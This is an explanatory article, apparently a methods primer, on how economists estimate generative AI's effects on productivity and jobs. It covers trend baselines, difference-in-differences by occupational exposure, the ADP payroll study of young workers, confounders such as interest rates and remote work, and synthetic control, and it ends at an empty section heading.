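As with the trend baselines for investment, the estimate also picks up everything else that has changed since.

One of the largest estimates of this kind comes from Verschuere and Cameron, who work for the trading firm Liminal Capital and summarized their research in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. They report that the sectors most exposed to AI are already 11 percentage points more productive than they were before 2022, and that output is $642 billion above its pre-2022 trend. Employment in those sectors is about 2.9 million below its pre-pandemic path, mostly because of slower hiring rather than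 more layoffs. Verschuere and Cameron disclose that they and their firm could benefit if AI-related assets rise in value.

Verschuere and Cameron describe the 11 points as a rise since before 2022, not a gap from a trend, and these sectors would have become more productive anyway. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), reports that labor productivity in industries that use AI intensively grew by an average of 2.9% a year through 2021. At that pace, it rises by 11% in less than four years. These industries don't match Verschuere and Cameron's sectors exactly, but the comparison suggests that the 11 points may include little or no acceleration.

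Verschuere and Cameron also find that exposure explains about 70% of the differences in productivity gains between sectors. But labor productivity in Highfill and Samuels' other industries grew by only 1.2% a year through 2021, so exposure and productivity growth could have been strongly linked before generative AI.

The $642 billion is a gap from a trend, so its size depends on which years are used to calculate the trend. The pandemic makes this choice unusually important because measured productivity jumped in 2020 and then fell back. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, considers this swing mostly a measurement artifact. For example, when restaurants and hotels laid off staff, average output per hour rose because the remaining jobs produced more per hour.

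The effect of such a bump is easy to see in an invented economy where AI does nothing. Productivity grows by exactly 1.5% a year from 2013 to 2026, except that the pandemic puts it 4% above this path in 2020 and 2021. Analysts fit a straight line to the logarithm of productivity, extend it to 2026 and attribute the gap to AI:

| Years used for the trend | Apparent effect of AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
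| 2013–2019 | 0% |
| 2013–2021 | −5% |
| 2017–2021 | −10% |
| 2020–2022 | +7% |

Only the analyst whose data end before the pandemic gets the right answer. The others treat the temporary rise, or the fall that followed, as part of the long-run trend, so their error grows with each year they project.

Ending the baseline before the pandemic avoids the bump, but the estimate then includes everything that has happened since early 2020. Verschuere and Cameron use a pre-pandemic baseline for employment, so their 2.9 million includes any jobs that the exposed sectors lost in the nearly three years between the start of the pandemic and the launch of ChatGPT. Their baseline for output is the trend before 2022. Because the starting points differ, the $642 billion and the 2.9 million jobs can't be read as two effects of the same cause.

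Even without the pandemic, there is no single normal rate of growth. According to Syverson, US labor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. That is 0.7 points a year faster than in the 2010s, which adds up to almost 3% over four years. But productivity grew by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, faster than it is growing today. Someone in 2022 who thought a repeat of either period was equally likely would have projected growth of about 2.2% a year, the same as the actual rate since then.

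### Industries that use AI and industries that don't

Highfill and Samuels avoid having to choose one trend for the whole economy by comparing industries with one another. They rank sectors by the share of firms that reported using AI in 2022 and count the top quarter as AI-intensive. This group covers information, professional services, real estate, company management and education. They take 2022 as the first year in which AI could have affected the wider economy, because public interest took off then, and compare growth in 2022 and 2023 with growth in the years through 2021. Their averages, in percent a year, are:

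| | Through 2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive | 0.75 | 2.01 | +1.26 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.47 | −0.41 | −0.88 |
| Labor productivity, AI-intensive | 2.91 | 2.99 | +0.08 |
| Labor productivity, other industries | 1.24 | 0.02 | −1.22 |

Subtracting the second change from the first gives 2.1 points a year for TFP, which is highly significant, and 1.3 points for labor productivity, which is only marginally significant. Almost all of the 1.3 points comes from a slowdown in the other industries. AI could still explain the difference if AI-intensive industries would have slowed just as much without it. But the other industries include transportation, hotels and restaurants, where the effects of the pandemic and recovery were far from typical, so it seems unlikely that the two groups would have followed parallel trends.

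The result also depends on which sectors count as AI-intensive. When Highfill and Samuels rank sectors by their use of AI in 2018 instead of 2022, the TFP estimate falls to 0.9 points and is no longer statistically significant. The only change in the top quarter is that finance and insurance replaces education. In both versions, labor contributed less to growth in AI-intensive industries, which is consistent with AI saving labor. Both versions also start the AI period in 2022. Highfill and Samuels plan further checks, including a different starting year.

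An effect of 2.1 points a year would be surprisingly large for that period. Only 5.2% of firms used AI in 2022, and ChatGPT came out a month before the year ended. AI users tend to be larger firms, but even if they produced a third of the output in AI-intensive industries, their TFP would have had to grow more than 6 points a year faster to account for the whole difference. The study also doesn't separate companies that use AI from those that make it, so some of the gain may belong to the makers. Highfill and Samuels were puzzled to find that computers and other IT equipment contributed less to growth in AI-intensive industries after 2021, whereas an AI-driven boom would suggest a larger contribution.

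### A pickup that started before ChatGPT

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. Syverson's work supports this, since he dates the start of the faster growth to mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released and when AI investment was still small compared with the economy. During the recovery from the pandemic, workers were changing jobs more often and people were starting more businesses, both of which can move workers to more productive firms. Syverson adds that AI may have started to contribute since then, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

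Differences between sectors fit this view too. In the Kansas City Fed study *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find that a few industries account for most of the pickup. Industries with more AI adoption have had faster productivity growth, but adoption explains little of the aggregate shift. Syverson also finds a positive relationship, but it is too weak to rule out chance. It becomes more than twice as strong if he leaves out retail, which had a large acceleration despite low AI use, but he warns against relying on a result that requires dropping an inconvenient sector. Verschuere and Cameron's 70% is therefore a much stronger result than other researchers find when they measure actual adoption instead of what AI could do.

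The results also depend on which productivity measure is used. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low productivity growth and estimates which kind the economy is in now. With data through the end of 2025, the probability of a high-growth period is 57% based on labor productivity but 21% based on TFP. Labor productivity has grown faster than TFP since 2022, which suggests that part of the pickup came from workers having more equipment and software. Some of that equipment is in the new data centers, so estimates of AI's effect based on labor productivity trends can include growth from the investment boom before AI has made anything more efficient.

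The task formula leads to a similar conclusion with mid-2026 inputs, which imply a TFP gain of 0.25% to 0.38%. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, additional investment makes the GDP gain two to three times as large as the TFP gain, so AI might have raised labor productivity by 0.5% to 1%. Labor productivity is almost 3% higher than it would be if it had grown at its 2010s pace. On these assumptions, AI explains at most about a third of that gap.

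### Gains that the statistics miss

Measured productivity can also hide an effect of AI. Syverson developed the main explanation, the productivity J-curve, with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock. To benefit from a technology like AI, companies have to train staff, redesign processes and reorganize departments. This work is an investment because it will help them produce more later. Statisticians would count an office built by employees as output, but they don't count a better organization. The accounts include the hours spent on this work but not what it produces, so measured productivity falls.

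Suppose a company with 100 employees produces $10 million a year and assigns five of them to reorganize its work around AI for two years. Sales fall to $9.5 million while the company still pays for 100 people's hours, so its measured productivity drops by 5%, although everyone is working as productively as before. Afterwards all 100 return to their usual jobs and sales reach $10.8 million. Measured TFP is now 8% higher than at the start, but this overstates the gain because the company is also using about $1 million of reorganization that the accounts don't count as an input. If such capital has to earn 20% a year to cover its cost, $200,000 of the extra sales is a return on it, and the true TFP gain is 6%. On a graph, measured productivity first dips below the true level and later rises above it, which gives the curve its name.

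A small amount of work on reorganizing companies around AI would be enough to hide AI's effect on productivity today. If US companies were devoting 1% of all working hours to this, measured labor productivity would be about 1% too low, as much as the largest gain that the task formula implies for mid-2026. For earlier technologies, Syverson and his coauthors found that measured productivity could be too low for well over a decade, with a cumulative error of more than 10%.

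The J-curve is a weak argument on its own, however, because productivity growth would be slow whether AI's benefits were hidden or nonexistent. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how much companies spend on retraining and reorganization, which most accounting systems don't record. Syverson thinks it is too early to say where the economy is on the curve. If the economy has already passed the dip, the statistics may be overstating AI's contribution.

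Statistical agencies also miss some output entirely. GDP largely excludes what people produce for themselves at home, so it leaves out most of the benefit to someone who uses a chatbot to plan a trip or fill in a tax form. Companies may get AI free or as part of a larger software package, which makes it hard to measure how much they use and how fast its quality improves. Computers caused similar difficulties. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked on how little they had done for productivity, and according to Highfill and Samuels, economists took about 13 years to agree that computers had contributed a great deal, partly because the data improved. Until 1999, the BEA counted companies' software purchases as an everyday expense instead of an investment, so its accounts missed part of the growth.

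## Comparing occupations by their exposure to AI

Employment is easier to measure than productivity, and payroll companies and statistical agencies track it separately for hundreds of occupations. Most studies of AI and employment use the occupations that AI can barely help with as a baseline for what would have happened in the exposed ones without AI. This avoids having to choose a trend for the whole economy.

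### What the regression estimates

The standard tool is a regression that extends difference-in-differences from two groups to many occupations with different exposure scores:

log employment (occupation, month) = occupation effect + month effect + β × exposure × after ChatGPT + error

The occupation effect absorbs permanent differences between occupations, such as cashiers always outnumbering actuaries. The month effect absorbs anything that changes employment by the same percentage in every occupation, such as a recession that hits them all equally. "After ChatGPT" is 0 until November 2022 and 1 from then on. β is therefore the extra change in employment after ChatGPT in an occupation with an exposure score of 1, compared with one with a score of 0.

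The same regression works for other outcomes. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, estimate a version for hourly wages in US finance, information, professional services and similar industries, and get a coefficient of −0.083 for 2025. The exposure scores of occupations at the 10th and 90th percentiles differ by about 0.6, so wages at the 90th percentile fell by 4.9% relative to wages at the 10th:

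exp(−0.083 × 0.6) − 1 ≈ −4.9%

The time effects absorb the missing intercept, which is whatever AI did to all occupations alike, so the regression doesn't show that AI cut wages in highly exposed occupations by 4.9%. It would have given nearly the same answer if AI had raised wages by 7% at the 10th percentile of exposure and by 2% at the 90th.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out in *The Broken Ladder* that using a score instead of two groups also requires an assumption beyond parallel trends. To read β as the effect of raising an occupation's exposure, a researcher must assume that different occupations would respond to the same exposure in the same way. That could easily be false. For example, customers might order much more software if it became cheaper, but firms probably wouldn't do more bookkeeping if that became cheaper.

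Researchers usually also run an event study, which estimates a separate β for each month or year. If the coefficients for periods before ChatGPT's release differ clearly from zero, there was a pre-trend.

### A shortfall of 19%

The best-known study of this kind uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare the two most exposed groups with the other three.

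Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. For every 100 jobs at the start, the exposed occupations ended with 89, and would have had 110 if they had kept pace:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment was therefore 19% below the baseline. This calculation needs no regression, but it depends heavily on the assumed 10% growth. If the exposed occupations would not have grown without AI, the shortfall would be 11%. Some of the growth in the less-exposed occupations may also have come from young people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs, in which case 19% is too high.

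Total employment at the sampled firms rose by 6.3%, compared with 3.1% for all US payrolls, probably because the sample leaves out firms that went out of business. This omission doesn't affect the 19% figure if it raised growth by the same proportion in both groups.

Young workers' total employment at these firms fell by only 1.9%. The more exposed occupations employed 57% of the age group at the start, so their decline lowered the total by about 6 percentage points, but growth in the other occupations offset most of that loss.

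### Why earlier versions reported 13% and 16%

The August 2025 version of the study reported a relative decline of 13%, and the November 2025 version 16%. Both are regression estimates that compare more and less exposed workers inside the same firm. The latest figure, 19%, comes from a different calculation, so the three can't be read as a steady deterioration. The regression gives every firm its own effect in every month, which absorbs any shock that changes employment at the firm by the same proportion for all exposure groups. For example, it absorbs a hiring freeze at a software company whose loans have become expensive.

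In November, Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave the underlying estimate as a decline of 15 log points, or 14% (exp(−0.15) ≈ 0.86). The 16% figure matches the reverse comparison, the growth of the less-exposed group relative to the exposed one.

Calculated the same way, the 19% figure would have been 15% eleven months earlier, with data through July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasize the simpler comparison because it requires no modeling choices.

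The within-firm estimates have also become less stable. About 30% of the payroll records lack a job title, and the latest version fills many of these gaps from workers' histories and matches titles to occupations more accurately. The estimate for the most exposed fifth of occupations was −11.7 log points in the original release. It is now −5.3 and statistically insignificant under the August 2025 sample rules. The estimate for the next fifth changed less, from −10.5 to −12.8. Under looser rules that keep more firms, the two estimates are −6.8 and −11.3, and both are significant.

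A shortfall of 19% is 21 log points, so the within-firm gap is between a third and a half of the raw gap. The rest of the raw gap may come from firms that employed many exposed young workers and were doing badly for other reasons. But if firms that use AI cut hiring of all kinds of workers, the firm effects also remove part of AI's effect, so the within-firm estimates could be too small.

### Education as a confounder or a channel

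Brynjolfsson and colleagues also test whether other characteristics of exposed occupations explain the gap. They compare young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records back to 2018, and add one characteristic at a time. The 95% ranges below follow from their standard errors:

| Characteristics controlled for | Gap in growth | 95% range |
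|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | −0.25 to −0.11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 | −0.26 to −0.10 |
| Remote work | −0.152 | −0.24 to −0.06 |
| Share of college graduates | −0.091 | −0.20 to +0.01 |
| All three | −0.080 | −0.19 to +0.03 |

Education is the only control that makes a large difference, and it halves the gap. There are two ways to interpret this.

College share could be a confounder, meaning that it affects employment independently of AI and is also correlated with exposure. The pandemic disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties, and employers may have become less willing to hire new graduates. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so they would have lost young workers even without AI. In this case, the estimate that controls for college share is better.

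An occupation's college share could also be part of how AI affects the occupation. Language models are good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. If employers hire fewer graduates because AI can supply that knowledge, the college share partly measures the occupation's exposure to AI. In that case, controlling for college share removes some of the effect that the researcher wants to estimate, and the estimate without the control, −0.179, is better.

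Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, but both ends are uncertain. The estimate that includes college share is compatible with no gap and with a gap as large as the original one. It is this imprecise because none of the least exposed occupations has a college share above 35%. Researchers therefore have almost no unexposed graduate jobs to compare with exposed ones, and weighting the comparison group can't solve this problem.

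Occupations with few graduates make it easier to separate the effect of AI from a slump in graduate hiring. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young workers' employment still fell in the most exposed group and grew in the least exposed one, which a graduate slump can't easily explain. In occupations where more than 70% have a degree, employment fell overall and exposure made much less difference, which fits a graduate slump better. AI and a slump in graduate hiring may both have contributed to the declines.

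### The decline before ChatGPT

The most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when office workers were more likely to keep their jobs. They have lost about 30 points since then. The first 13 or so, which roughly erased the earlier gain, came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the other 17 or so came after.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if exposed occupations had only been losing their pandemic gains, the decline should have stopped once those gains were gone. Instead it continued for more than three years. This is a good argument against that explanation, but it doesn't rule out a longer decline that began before ChatGPT. The decline didn't speed up after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The gap fell by 13 points in the 29 months before the release, or about 5.4 points a year, and by 17 or 18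 points in the 43 months after it, or about 5 points a year.

Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations was rising from early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release, while AI was improving and spreading. They also studied new graduates, using more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2013 to 2020 moved into the most exposed jobs at nearly identical rates, but the classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of those jobs, and this gap also appeared months before ChatGPT came out. The same two classes were underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, so the problem wasn't specific to work that AI can do.

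The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the payroll study, separations, which include layoffs and resignations, fell at least as much among exposed young workers as among others. The decline in exposed young workers' employment came mainly from reduced hiring, which unemployment claims largely miss. But the LinkedIn data do cover first jobs, and they also show the problems starting before ChatGPT was released.

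### Bounds for imperfect parallel trends

A pre-trend doesn't have to make an estimate worthless. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed a method for calculating how far a conclusion depends on the assumption. They start from the fact that a measured gap has two parts:

measured gap = effect of AI + divergence that would have happened anyway

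Nobody can observe how far more and less exposed occupations would have drifted apart without ChatGPT, but the pre-trend gives an idea of how large that drift could be. One rule limits the drift from one period to the next after ChatGPT's release to M times the largest such change before it. If M is 0, parallel trends holds exactly, while an M of 1 means the groups could have drifted apart after the release as fast as they ever did before it. The analyst calculates the range of possible effects for several values of M and reports the breakdown value, the smallest M at which the range includes zero.

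The payroll figures allow a rough version of this calculation. It ignores sampling error, which the full method includes, and uses the decline of 5.4 points a year before ChatGPT as the largest earlier change. Over the 3.6 years to June 2026, the gap fell by 18 points:

| M | Divergence without AI | Possible effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −18 points |
| 0.5 | up to 10 points either way | −28 to −8 |
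| 1 | up to 19 points either way | −37 to +1 |

The breakdown value is about 0.9, so the conclusion that AI reduced employment holds if the later divergence was at most nine-tenths as fast as the earlier one. The gap grew faster at the start of the pandemic than it shrank afterwards, so using that rise as the benchmark would give a lower breakdown value.

Another of Rambachan and Roth's rules limits how much the slope of the divergence can change from one period to the next. In the strictest case the slope can't change at all, so the analyst extends the pre-trend in a straight line. Extended this way, the trend from mid-2020 to November 2022 reaches −19 points by June 2026. The actual figure is −18, which leaves no negative effect to attribute to AI.

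Applying these bounds still requires deciding whether the pandemic years are a fair guide. Exposed occupations rose and fell by 13 points because offices could operate remotely and restaurants couldn't, and nothing comparable has happened since 2022. Someone who considers those years irrelevant can accept a small M and attribute most of the gap to AI. If the decline after 2020 reflects a lasting change in how employers fill office jobs, M should be close to 1.

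### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google attributed the decline found in the payroll study to the rate increases. If they are right, the hiring of young people must be more sensitive to interest rates in exposed occupations than in others.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used earlier estimates of how each occupation responds to the Fed's decisions to test whether interest rates explain the gap. Occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates on average, partly because construction is very sensitive and barely exposed. Controlling for rates therefore leaves the gap at −0.178. But the researchers acknowledge that the estimates are based on the years before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may be a poor guide to how the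 2022 rate increases affected software companies and consultancies.

Frank and colleagues found no separate effect of exposure after ChatGPT once they accounted for interest rates, but their test favors that result. Rates were near zero until March 2022 and have been much higher ever since ChatGPT came out, so "exposure when rates are high" and "exposure after ChatGPT" cover almost the same months. A regression can hardly separate their effects, and the estimates depend mostly on the few months when rates were rising but ChatGPT wasn't yet available.

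Higher interest rates could explain why the decline began, but they are a poor explanation for why it continued. Rates stopped rising in 2023 and then fell, yet the gap among young workers kept widening through mid-2026. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also argues that although rates affect employment overall, they don't explain why entry-level hiring should suffer so much more.

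Two other possible explanations are that the technology industry hired too many people during the pandemic, and that a change in US tax law forced companies from 2022 to spread deductions for software development over five years. Neither can explain much of the payroll result, because excluding computer occupations leaves the gap essentially unchanged and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

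### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler make the strongest case for a rival cause, remote work. Working from home makes it harder to supervise and train beginners, so employers may prefer experienced staff. Remote work also spread in nearly the same occupations that AI can help with. Their rankings of 683 occupations by the two measures have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both lists, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

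They use records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Their main outcome is the share of new hires who go into junior positions. The estimates below compare occupations within states, and show the change in that share from 2023 to 2025, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure:

| | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
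|---|---|---|
| Exposure to AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Exposure to remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |

A study that considered only AI would get −1.34 and might blame AI for all of it. The formula for omitted variable bias shows where the number comes from. In these data, an occupation that is one standard deviation more exposed to AI is on average about 0.655 standard deviations more exposed to remote work, a figure implied by the estimates themselves. The AI-only estimate therefore adds 0.655 times the effect of remote work to AI's own effect:

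−0.41 + 0.655 × (−1.42) ≈ −1.34

On these estimates, remote work accounts for about 70% of the apparent effect of AI. Lambert and Schindler also look at actual remote work. Firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted toward experienced workers, even compared with firms whose occupations were similarly exposed to both AI and remote work. They couldn't test AI the same way because they had no equally broad measure of firms' actual use of it.

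Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite when they ran almost the same regression on their own payroll records. In their data, AI exposure reduced the junior share of hires by 1.06 points by 2025 when estimated alone and by 1.52 points when estimated together with remote work, whose effect became slightly positive. The difference probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler take hires from online résumés and identify junior positions partly from job titles, whereas the payroll study uses workers' ages. Employers could retitle a "junior" job "associate" without hiring anyone older.

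The payroll version has its own weakness. With both exposures included, its AI coefficient for 2018 is −0.59 relative to 2019. Generative AI can't have caused that difference, which is more than a third the size of the 2025 estimate.

Evidence from a third source falls between the two. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, use the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government household survey that asks people whether they work remotely. Their estimated decline in young workers stays almost the same when they control for changes in remote work, but shrinks by up to half when they also control for the level of remote work.

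In the payroll data, young workers' employment also grew less in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Remote work may also have turned office work into digital tasks that software can take over, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues. If so, controlling for remote work removes part of AI's effect, which is the same problem that arises with education.

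### Payroll records and government surveys

ADP's clients aren't a random sample of US employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their results with the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations was −0.132 in ADP's payroll data and −0.022 in the survey. The survey's 95% range, −0.055 to +0.011, includes zero but not the payroll figure.

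The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where the gaps are −0.231 and −0.213. They disagree most about education, health care and public administration, where the gap is −0.074 in the payroll data but +0.245 in the survey, meaning that exposed occupations grew much faster than others in the survey. The white-collar industries where the sources agree employ 34% of young workers in the payroll sample but only about 22% in the survey.

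Changes in the survey's population weights may explain some of the difference. Without the weights, the survey's gap widens to −0.047, which is still barely a third of the payroll figure. Exposed young workers may also have found jobs at small new firms that the payroll sample leaves out. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate for the country as a whole, although it may be reasonable for young people in office-based industries.

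More recent survey data do show a decline. Dominski and colleagues found that between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between office support jobs and computer jobs. For three-year periods ending in 2025, the decline was only 3 to 5%, which may partly explain why American Community Survey data, which end in 2024, show little decline. The same regressions show no such pattern for 2017 to 2022.

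Researchers also disagree about wages. Azar and colleagues find lower wages in exposed occupations and no detectable change in total employment, while the payroll study finds fewer young workers and little difference in base pay. The employment results are compatible, because 22-to-25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and a shortfall of 19% among them would lower total employment by less than 2%. The wage results are harder to reconcile. Azar and colleagues report that starting wages at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen 10.8% by 2026 relative to those at the 10th, but payroll records show no clear link between exposure and young people's starting pay. Many of the starting wages in the first study are a data company's estimates, but wages in job advertisements, which are not estimates, also fell by 8.7%.

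### Changing the exposure measure

All of these results depend on which occupations count as exposed. The payroll study repeated its comparison with five other measures of exposure, and young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13% with each. This agreement makes it less likely that errors in any one measure explain the result. But it can't rule out confounders, because most measures rank the same kinds of office work near the top, and anything else that reduces employment in office work would produce the same pattern.

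Dominski and colleagues use an exposure score that changes as AI improves, from chatbots to reasoning models and then to agents that carry out long tasks. Most of the decline they estimate in young workers comes from office support and especially customer service, and it mainly affects those without a degree. Technical occupations contribute little, although AI's abilities advanced most there and the largest declines might be expected there if AI were the cause. AI may replace routine service work more easily than programming, even if it can speed up both, or demand for software may have grown as it became cheaper. A single exposure score does not capture either effect.

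Other measures use records of what people ask AI systems to do. These show actual use, but the users of one company's product aren't a representative sample of workers. *Who Uses AI* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations with the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude but 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers account for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment. Relative to employment, the first group is overrepresented by a factor of about 9 and the second is underrepresented by a factor of about 13.

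Yin and Ogut tested how much the source of the conversations matters by running the same employment regression ten times, using several releases of Claude data and data from Microsoft's Copilot. They kept the workers, years and task ratings the same. The size of the estimate varied by a factor of 1.9. One standard deviation of exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest consumer data from Claude and by 0.22 points with the latest. Replacing Claude's consumer data with data from its business customers reversed the sign of the estimate in every release that had both.

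Yin and Ogut then divided each occupation's score by its overrepresentation, so that the measure reflects the workforce instead of the customer base. The estimate shrank by 93% for Claude and was no longer distinguishable from zero. For Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, it shrank by 42% and remained significant. They treat the original and corrected estimates as the ends of a range for the true relationship. The range is valid if users' choice of tasks within each occupation distorts the measure in the same direction as the mix of occupations does.

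The correction suits a measure of what AI could do for each occupation, which is how Yin and Ogut define exposure. It may go too far for a measure of actual use. Programmers are overrepresented partly because they use AI more than cooks do, and dividing by that overrepresentation discards information about where AI could already be affecting employment.

This problem also affects some of the best evidence that AI caused the payroll gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Claude conversations to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. An increase of one standard deviation in the first kind of use was associated with a fall of about 10% in young workers' employment, while the second kind had no significant association. Interest rates and remote work wouldn't be expected to produce this pattern. It also appears in later releases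 of the Claude data, but those cover the same company's customers, who may use AI differently from other workers in their occupations.

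## Synthetic control and its limits

Comparisons by exposure usually treat less-exposed occupations as one group, although cooks, electricians and care workers had very different trends before ChatGPT. Synthetic control builds a closer match. A researcher finds a weighted average of several unaffected units, such as occupations or countries, that reproduces the affected unit's past, then uses the same weights to construct the no-AI baseline. The units available for the average are called the donor pool.

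Economists developed synthetic control for events that affect one large unit, when no other single unit resembles it closely enough. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) illustrates the method with German reunification in 1990. The best match for West Germany was a mix of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. In the 1980s this mix had an average GDP per person of $15,802, almost the same as West Germany's $15,809. A simple average of 16 rich countries was $13,669. The gap that opened between West Germany and the mix after 1990 is the estimated effect of reunification.

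### A mix of three occupations

In an invented example, AI reaches claims handlers in year 4 but doesn't affect three other occupations. Employment, in thousands, is:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers | 96 | 98 | 102 | 99 |
| Electricians | 100 | 104 | 110 | 115 |
| Cooks | 90 | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| Care aides | 60 | 70 | 80 | 92 |

The algorithm looks for three weights that are not negative, add up to one and make this sum as small as possible:

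mismatch = sum over years 1 to 3 of (claims handlers − weighted mix of donors)²

Equal weights on all three donors give a mismatch of 342. An even split between electricians and cooks reduces it to 7.25, and a split of 60% electricians and 40% cooks reduces it to zero, so care aides get no weight. In year 4 the weighted average is 0.6 × 115 + 0.4 × 90 = 105. Actual employment is 99, so the estimated effect of AI is −6, or 6,000 fewer jobs. Ordinary difference-in-differences with all three donors would give −10.6, because care aides were growing much faster than claims handlers before AI arrived.

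The rules about weights keep the baseline within the range of the donors' actual outcomes. They also tend to give weight to only a few donors, so readers can see what makes up the baseline and judge whether it is sensible.

To find out whether a gap of 6,000 is unusual, the researcher repeats the procedure for each donor, pretending that AI reached that occupation instead. Some of these placebo units have no good match even before the event, so Abadie recommends comparing ratios:

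ratio = typical gap after the event / typical gap before it

The p-value is the share of all units, including the affected one, with a ratio at least as large as the affected unit's. Claims handlers rank first because their match before AI is perfect. But with four units, the p-value can't be lower than 1/4. A study of one affected unit needs at least 19 donors to reach 0.05.

Another check is to pretend the event happened earlier. When Abadie and his coauthors moved German reunification back to 1980, the mix still followed West Germany closely until 1990, when the gap opened.

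The method can work even if parallel trends fails. Suppose that without AI, each occupation's employment depends on a common trend and on shocks that hit some occupations harder than others:

employment without AI = common trend + shock × the occupation's sensitivity + noise

If the mix is as sensitive to the shock as the affected occupation, the shock moves both equally and cancels out of the difference between them. A close match over many years suggests that the sensitivities are similar, but only for the kinds of shocks that happened in those years. For example, a match over the low-interest years of 2020 and 2021 is little evidence of which occupations would lose jobs when rates rose. A good match is even less informative when the record is short and noisy, because with enough donors some mix will fit by chance.

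### Adding time weights and a constant gap

Synthetic control fails when the affected unit is larger or richer than every donor. If there had been 30,000 more claims handlers in every year of the example, no mix of donors could have matched their number. The closest match would have been electricians alone, and the gap in year 4 would have been 129 − 115 = +14, which has the wrong sign.

Doudchenko and Imbens (2016), in *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods*, proposed allowing a permanent gap between the affected unit and its baseline, as difference-in-differences does. Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, combine this with weights on time periods. Their estimator is:

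effect = [T(after) − Σₜ λₜ T(t)] − Σⱼ ωⱼ [Dⱼ(after) − Σₜ λₜ Dⱼ(t)]

T is the average outcome of the affected units, and Dⱼ is the outcome of donor j. "After" means the average over all periods since the event, while t runs over the periods before it. The first bracket is the change in the affected units, and the rest is the change in the weighted donors. Ordinary difference-in-differences is the special case that weights all donors equally and all earlier periods equally.

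The donor weights ωⱼ come from almost the same problem as before. They minimize

Σₜ [ω₀ + Σⱼ ωⱼ Dⱼ(t) − T(t)]² + penalty

The constant ω₀ absorbs the permanent gap, so the mix only has to move in parallel with the affected units. The penalty rises when a few donors carry most of the weight, which spreads the weights more widely. The time weights λₜ minimize

Σⱼ [λ₀ + Σₜ λₜ Dⱼ(t) − Dⱼ(after)]²

They are higher for the earlier periods that best predict the donors' later outcomes, up to a constant. Both sets of weights are non-negative and add up to one.

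Without the penalty, the version of the example with 30,000 extra claims handlers again has donor weights of 60% and 40%, and all the time weight falls on year 3. Between years 3 and 4, claims handlers decline by 3 and the donor mix grows by 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3, so the estimate is −3 − 3 = −6, which is correct.

The choice of method can considerably change an estimate from real data. California raised its cigarette tax in 1989, and Arkhangelsky and colleagues estimate that this reduced yearly sales per person by 27.4 packs using difference-in-differences, 19.8 using synthetic control and 13.4 using their own method. Sales in California and the other states were clearly not moving in parallel before the increase, so the difference-in-differences estimate is the least credible.

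### Wages and employment in Finland

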